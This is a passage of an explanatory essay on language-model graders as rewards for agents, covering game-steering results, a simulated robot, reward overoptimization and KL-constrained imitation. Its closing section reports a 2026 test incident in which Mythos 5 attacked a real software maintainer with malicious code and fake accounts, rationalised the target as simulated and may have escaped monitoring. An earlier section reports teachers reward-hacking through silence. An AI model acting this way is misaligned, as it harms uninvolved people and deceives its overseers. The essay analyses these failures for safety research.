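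π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_moral(a)

where P_agent comes from an agent trained only for points, and P_moral comes from a classifier that favors actions without a given violation. With α at 0, the agent plays as it was trained to. With α at 1, the classifier chooses alone.

| Agent | Points (% of maximum) | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
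| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Moral penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |

Violations are relative to a random player's. Each steered agent was steered to avoid one kind of violation. The steered figures for killing and deception come from the agents steered against killing and deception respectively, and those in the first two columns are averages over all the targets.

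The penalty during training cut violations by 35 percent and lowered scores by 7 percent. Steering with α at 0.5 cut total violations only slightly more and lowered scores by nearly half. With α at 1, the agents killed and deceived far less, but they scored no better than a player choosing at random. Mujtaba and colleagues call their method superior in ethical behavior. Its advantage is small for total violations and large for particular targets, but an agent that no longer plays the game effectively also has fewer opportunities to commit violations.

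Users can adjust or remove steering without retraining the agent. Steering can also undo a penalty from training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the penalized agents toward violations, they deceived and killed about as much as agents that had never had a penalty. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to killing.

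### A war game and a living room

In both sets of games, the researchers asked for the moral penalty. Their results show that a language model's moral judgments can change an agent's behavior, and how that change affects its performance in the game. They don't show that a grader asked only about progress would add such judgments. The NetHack experiments come closer to testing this, but the agent's gentler treatment of its pet in those experiments has a simpler explanation than inherited kindness.

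If a grader adds its own moral penalty, whether that is a fault depends on the job. In the war game, the player wants an enemy that attacks. A penalty for shelling a town is a distortion because it makes the game worse and protects no real person. But suppose an owner tells a robot to vacuum the living room as fast as it can, and shoving aside a dog asleep on the rug would save two minutes. Nearly every owner would want the robot to go around the dog, even if they didn't mention it. A penalty for shoving the dog therefore belongs to u in r = u + p, because u includes wishes the user never stated.

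Hendrycks and colleagues argue for counting fictional harm as well. Developers may train future agents on large collections of games, and an agent that learns there that murder is rewarded could carry the habit elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues don't test this. The argument has some force for an agent that will move from games into people's homes, but very little for one that will only ever command tanks in a video game.

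Even where harm matters, nearly banning harmful acts is a crude way to account for it. The Jiminy Cricket labels mark an act as immoral if it is bad in some respect, even if other considerations might outweigh this. Subtracting 10 from the act's value means that almost nothing can outweigh it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) notes that some goals in the MACHIAVELLI games are immoral in themselves, and that betrayal may sometimes be the more ethical option. Betraying a tyrant to save a village, for example, would still count as a violation.

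The algebra also gives an awkward result when the user wants the harm. If an owner tells the robot to shut the neighbor's cat in a shed, a grader that penalizes this changes the best policy for that owner, so it is a distortion by definition. But the neighbor would call that change the intended effect, as would many robot makers, who may have asked for such a penalty to stop their customers from doing this.

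A designer can keep these cases apart by asking the grader two questions, one about progress and one about harm, and giving the harm answer its own weight. The studio can then set that weight to zero, and the robot maker can set it high and lock it. This works only if moral judgments stay out of the answer about progress. To check that, researchers could have the base and chat versions of one language model grade the same war-game captions for progress alone. They could then train one agent on each set of labels, and a third on the chat model's labels with the base model's answers filling the gaps left by refusals. If the chat-trained agent attacks too little and the third agent doesn't, the missing comparisons caused it. If both attack too little, the chat model is marking attacks down.

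## Whether inherited human priors make agents safer

In the text games, agents did less harm when researchers added a moral penalty. A more ambitious hope is that a grader with human common sense and values will restrain agents even where nobody thought to specify a penalty. The claim is that among agents trained for the same objective, those whose reward also carries human priors do less unintended harm. Testing this requires a measure of harm that doesn't come from the grader, because a grader will usually rate an agent trained on its own scores as safe.

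Whether inherited human priors make an agent safer may depend on when the harm happens. During training, an agent does harm because it hasn't yet learned better, while after training the harm depends on what the reward-maximizing policy involves. Strong optimization, by a capable agent or a long search, may find behavior unlike anything the designer or the grader has encountered.

### A robot that is not waterproof

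In *LMPriors* (2022), Choi, Cundy and colleagues tested the claim on a simulated robot that has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. The task reward in this experiment had no penalty for entering the water. The island comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments.

The researchers had GPT-3 judge the robot's moves. Their prompt included the sentence "The robot is not waterproof" and three examples: entering a blank square is neutral, entering a square with a pit is bad, and entering a square with money is good. It then asked about a square at a given distance from the water. The added reward was the probability of the answer "good" minus the probability of "bad":

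| Squares from the water | Wording in the prompt | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | −1 |
| 1 | close to | −0.3 |
| 2 | neither close nor far from | 0.6 |
| 3 | far from | 0.95 |

Choi and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 steps per run, with ten runs using this reward and ten without it. The agents entered the water an average of 8,278 times per run without the reward, or about once every 12 steps, and 2,917 times with it, or about once every 34 steps. Agents in both groups found the best policy.

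The prior therefore reduced harm during training by 65 percent but made no difference to the finished agents. The task reward was enough to teach the robot to stay out of the water, probably because entering the water ends the episode, as *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) notes, and the robot can then no longer reach the goal.

Even the improved figure, nearly 3,000 falls during training, is poor by the standard of the environment's designers, who require the agent to stay out of the water at all times, including while it learns. Outside a simulation, each fall could destroy a robot. Common learning algorithms explore by making random moves, and a reward can't prevent a random move into the water.

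The added reward also isn't potential-based, so it could have changed the best policy by rewarding the robot for lingering inland. That didn't happen here, but Choi and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping for designers worried about it.

### What the hint leaves unproved

The researchers supplied most of the relevant knowledge. They told GPT-3 about the hazard, gave it a similar example with a pit, and described the distance to the water in words. GPT-3 only had to infer that a robot that isn't waterproof should stay out of the water and preferably not go too near it. Anyone who knew enough to write the prompt could have written a penalty for water instead. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that in the same environment, a standard agent without a language model learned to recognize risky squares and explored efficiently when it could observe its distance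 from the water.

The experiment shows that a language model can turn a hazard described in the prompt into a useful reward. It doesn't show that the model would have penalized water without that description, or that it would have protected something the user forgot to mention. Researchers could test the first by removing the description, and the second by adding a sleeping cat to the island, leaving it out of the prompt, and counting how often each agent runs into it.

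Water is also the wrong hazard for measuring harm after training, because the task reward already discourages entering it. The box-pushing environment from the same set would be better. In it, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push the box where it can't be recovered. The episode continues afterwards, so a reward based only on reaching the goal doesn't discourage such a push.

The best evidence of reduced harm in trained agents still comes from the text games, where the researchers had asked for the penalty. In NetHack, nobody asked the grader to protect pets, but the agent that killed its pet less often also had less incentive to kill it. Neither result shows that an inherited prior made a trained agent safer without prompting.

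### Reasons to expect a benefit

The strongest reason to think inherited human priors make agents safer is that designers forget hazards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a designer who wants a robot to avoid objects that cause damage normally has to know every such object in the environment. Any object the designer leaves out carries no penalty. A language model's training text describes far more hazards than a designer is likely to list.

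Their own system uses this knowledge in a limited way, because the user still has to state the constraint. One language model condenses the user's sentence, and another embeds both the result and a description of what the agent is doing. If the two are similar enough, the system counts a violation. The agent then maximizes

expected reward − α × expected violations

and the training adjusts α so that the agent stays within the allowed number of violations. This saves the designer from guessing how much a violation should cost. In a grid world and a robot simulation, the agents performed well while keeping to the constraints. But matching a description to a stated rule is easier than noticing a hazard that no rule covers.

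Human priors may also help because they put at least some weight on things that a hand-written reward omits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximizing a function of only some of the things people care about can be arbitrarily bad for the rest.

Even a rough prior could help. Suppose a cleaning robot divides 10 units of effort between speed and care, and the owner's benefit is speed × care. The best division is 5 and 5, for a benefit of 25. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot puts all 10 units into speed, and the benefit is 0. If a rough prior gives care a tenth of its proper weight, so that the reward is speed × care^0.1, the robot spends about 9.1 units on speed and 0.9 on care. The benefit is then 8.3, about a third of the maximum.

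The last reason is that human priors keep behavior recognizable. A person watching a robot can step in only if they can tell what it is doing, and a reward that favors familiar actions makes this easier. The same reward works less well for users who want something unusual. Familiar behavior can also be harmful, and the person watching may not notice the harm because the behavior looks normal.

### How optimization finds the gaps

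A learned grader is most reliable on events like those in its training data. Training an agent to maximize the grader's scores can lead the agent to events unlike those, where the scores are less reliable.

Suppose the grader wrongly approves one harmful shortcut in 1,000. An agent that tries 10 different shortcuts has a 1 percent chance of finding an approved one. If it tries 1,000, the chance is 63 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. A more thorough search makes the agent more dangerous even though the grader's accuracy stays the same.

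Adding a second language model as a grader would help a great deal if the two graders made independent mistakes. Both would approve only one harmful shortcut in a million, and an agent that tried 5,000 would have a 0.5 percent chance of finding one that both approved. But if both graders inherited the same blind spot from the same kind of text, they would approve the same shortcuts, and the second would add nothing. Models built on the same base tend to share biases, so agreement between several language models is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

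Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) that measured the effect of optimizing against an imperfect grader. It used a "real" reward and a simpler substitute that gave similar scores to ordinary behavior. As training on the substitute carried the policy further from its starting point, the real reward followed a curve of roughly this form:

real reward = a·d − b·d²

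Here d measures how far the policy has moved. The real reward rises until d reaches a/(2b), then falls, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Testing the grader on ordinary behavior would reveal little of this pattern.

Designers can also remove a helpful prior by accident when they select for performance. *DrEureka* (2024) extends Eureka's reward programs to physical robots. The language model sometimes includes safety terms in these programs without being asked, such as a penalty for straining the motors. But a robot can often score higher in simulation by straining its motors or moving unnaturally, so choosing programs by their simulation score favors those without safety terms. *DrEureka* therefore asks for safety in the prompt.

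Another worry is that human writing contains many examples of people who succeed by deceiving others or gaining power. A grader asked which event shows more progress might score a bluff that worked above an honest offer that failed. This is a concern, not a measured effect. Learning about deceit from text also need not make a grader favor it, and only what the grader favors enters the reward. But a grader that penalizes violence heavily and lying lightly might still reduce violence at the expense of more deceit, since agents that killed less in the MACHIAVELLI games tended to deceive more.

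Power-seeking doesn't depend on human text. Cohen and colleagues cite a formal result by Turner and colleagues (2021) that the best policies for a wide range of goals tend to gain power, meaning the ability to achieve other goals. An agent with a hand-written reward has this tendency too, so the tendency is an argument against human priors only if they strengthen it. They might strengthen it indirectly by making the agent more capable, as when Llama 2's preferences helped a NetHack agent survive long enough to fake its meeting with the Oracle.

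### Staying close to an imitator of people

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the penalty for drifting from the original model, also used in preference training, as a common safeguard against such problems. Human priors then constrain the policy rather than influence how the reward scores events. Cohen and colleagues argue that this constraint can fail even when the original model imitates trustworthy people very well.

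KL divergence measures how far the agent departs from the imitator, and the agent has a fixed budget for it. An agent that is certain to take an action uses up ln(1/q) of the budget, where q is the probability that the imitator would take that action. A budget of 10 therefore allows an action that the imitator would take with a probability of 1 in 22,026. No finite budget allows an action that the imitator has exactly zero probability of taking.

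But a good imitator rarely assigns an action a probability of exactly 0, because it has seen only a sample of what people do. Suppose a housekeeper would never switch off the smoke alarm, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is at distance 0 from it but infinitely far from the housekeeper.

The main theorem goes further. It considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could have produced the housekeeper's recorded behavior, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Two of these programs might be:

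- Act like the housekeeper.
- Act like the housekeeper until the first power cut, then do whatever earns the most reward.

If the records contain no power cut, both programs fit them equally well. Suppose the longer one needs 14 extra bits, an unrealistically small number that keeps the arithmetic simple. It then has 1/2¹⁴, or 1/16,384, of the shorter one's weight. When the power fails, the imitator must assign a probability of roughly that size to the housekeeper starting to chase reward. Switching to that behavior uses about ln(16,384), or 9.7, of the agent's budget of 10. Most of this is used at the switch, because the imitator then assigns a high probability to the behavior continuing.

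This matters only if pursuing the reward leads to bad behavior, which is the situation the constraint is meant to guard against. A longer record doesn't help much, because it may come to include power cuts, but some other simple event will not have happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record lengthens, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

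### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral, a base model, played the student and served as the imitator. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive a small classifier rated the reply. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

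The trained teachers learned to say little or nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. This increases the total reward because each conversation has a fixed length of 256 tokens. For example, eight ordinary exchanges of 32 tokens would earn at most 8 in total, while 32 empty exchanges of 8 tokens would earn 16. Teachers with a budget of 20 also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

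The first few silent turns used most of the budget, and later ones used almost none. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the teachers with a budget of 10 stayed close to the model of human text while moving further from actual human behavior. Making the conversations longer without raising the total budget did not make silence less frequent.

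The experiment supports only part of the theory. The teachers found a simple, inhuman behavior, silence, that the imitator had failed to rule out. But silence is simple in itself, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-seeking behavior is generally simple enough to use little of the budget. The ideal imitator in the theorem is also impossible to build. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone building more careful imitators. That is reasonable, but the theorem proves only that a bad policy exists within the budget, not that ordinary training will find it.

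Using a small enough budget works, but it gives up much of the benefit of training. Total variation distance, a common alternative measure of distance, is worse. Under that constraint, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the flawed reward, even if the imitator is perfect.

Cohen and colleagues prefer to change the imitator. Their "pessimistic" version keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give a 0, 1 and 20 percent chance that the housekeeper switches off the alarm, the pessimistic imitator uses 0, and the agent can't switch it off. When the models' probabilities differ, the lowest ones add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help the rest of the time. As long as the set includes the correct model, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as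 close to the real person. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would need a person on call.

The reward in the experiment was a crude measure of cheerfulness, so none of this shows that a language-model *reward* fails. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the trained ones 85 to 89 percent of the time, so a reward based on its judgments might well have discouraged silence. But these teachers hadn't trained on those judgments, and doing so could have led them to some other behavior that GPT-3.5 wrongly rated highly.

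Ignorance about new situations can also weaken a reward. If a grader cannot judge whether an unfamiliar act is good, it may prefer that act in about half of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then places the act in the middle of the scale, above everything the grader recognizes as bad. A designer could borrow the pessimistic approach and use the lowest score from several graders, though this fails if they all miss the same problem.

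### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

A language model's judgment can be better than its conduct, which might be a reason to use its judgments as a reward. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), gives evidence of this from a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

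Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test into the model's summary of its own earlier work. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

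From about four clarifications onward, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people.

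As a grader, GPT-3 read that the island robot wasn't waterproof and concluded that the robot should avoid water. Mythos 5 could also draw the right conclusion from the facts about the maintainer, but it didn't act on that conclusion as an agent. An explicit ban changed its behavior far more than the facts that should have implied one.

Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Using judgments as a reward has one important advantage here, because a grader can check every action for harm, whether or not the agent has considered it. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect, from only indirect evidence, that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. A penalty for harm would work against that incentive.

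The penalty would have to be large enough, and the grader's judgments accurate enough, to outweigh the benefit of attacking. Suppose completing the task is worth 1, and an attack raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent. If the agent receives a penalty of c for each attack the grader recognizes as harmful, the penalty deters the agent only when c times the chance of recognition exceeds 0.5. The grader must therefore recognize more than 50 percent of attacks if c is 1, or more than 10 percent if c is 5. But if the grader also objects to 1 percent of harmless steps, then with c at 5 an honest attempt with 20 steps receives an average penalty of 1. This exceeds the attempt's expected reward of 0.4, so the agent does best by not attempting the task.

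The investigation also gives reasons to distrust the judgments. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. As the task continued, the model also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated, without evidence to justify the change.

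A grader should therefore judge the agent's actions in a fresh prompt that includes independent facts about who might be affected. It should probably not rely on the agent's own explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would likely have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's faulty reasoning made it look acceptable. An agent trained against a grader that relies on its explanations might just learn to write more convincing ones.

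The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap between judgment and conduct was clear in just three of the models. A designer's choice of question could therefore make the reward much less useful.

Nobody in this investigation trained a model on its own judgments of harm, so it is unknown whether this would close the gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that existing alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A reward for good judgment on short cases could have the same weakness, so the training would need to include long tasks where causing harm is the easiest way to succeed. Measuring the improvement would also be difficult. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often in AISI's wider set of simulated tests, but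 they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment.
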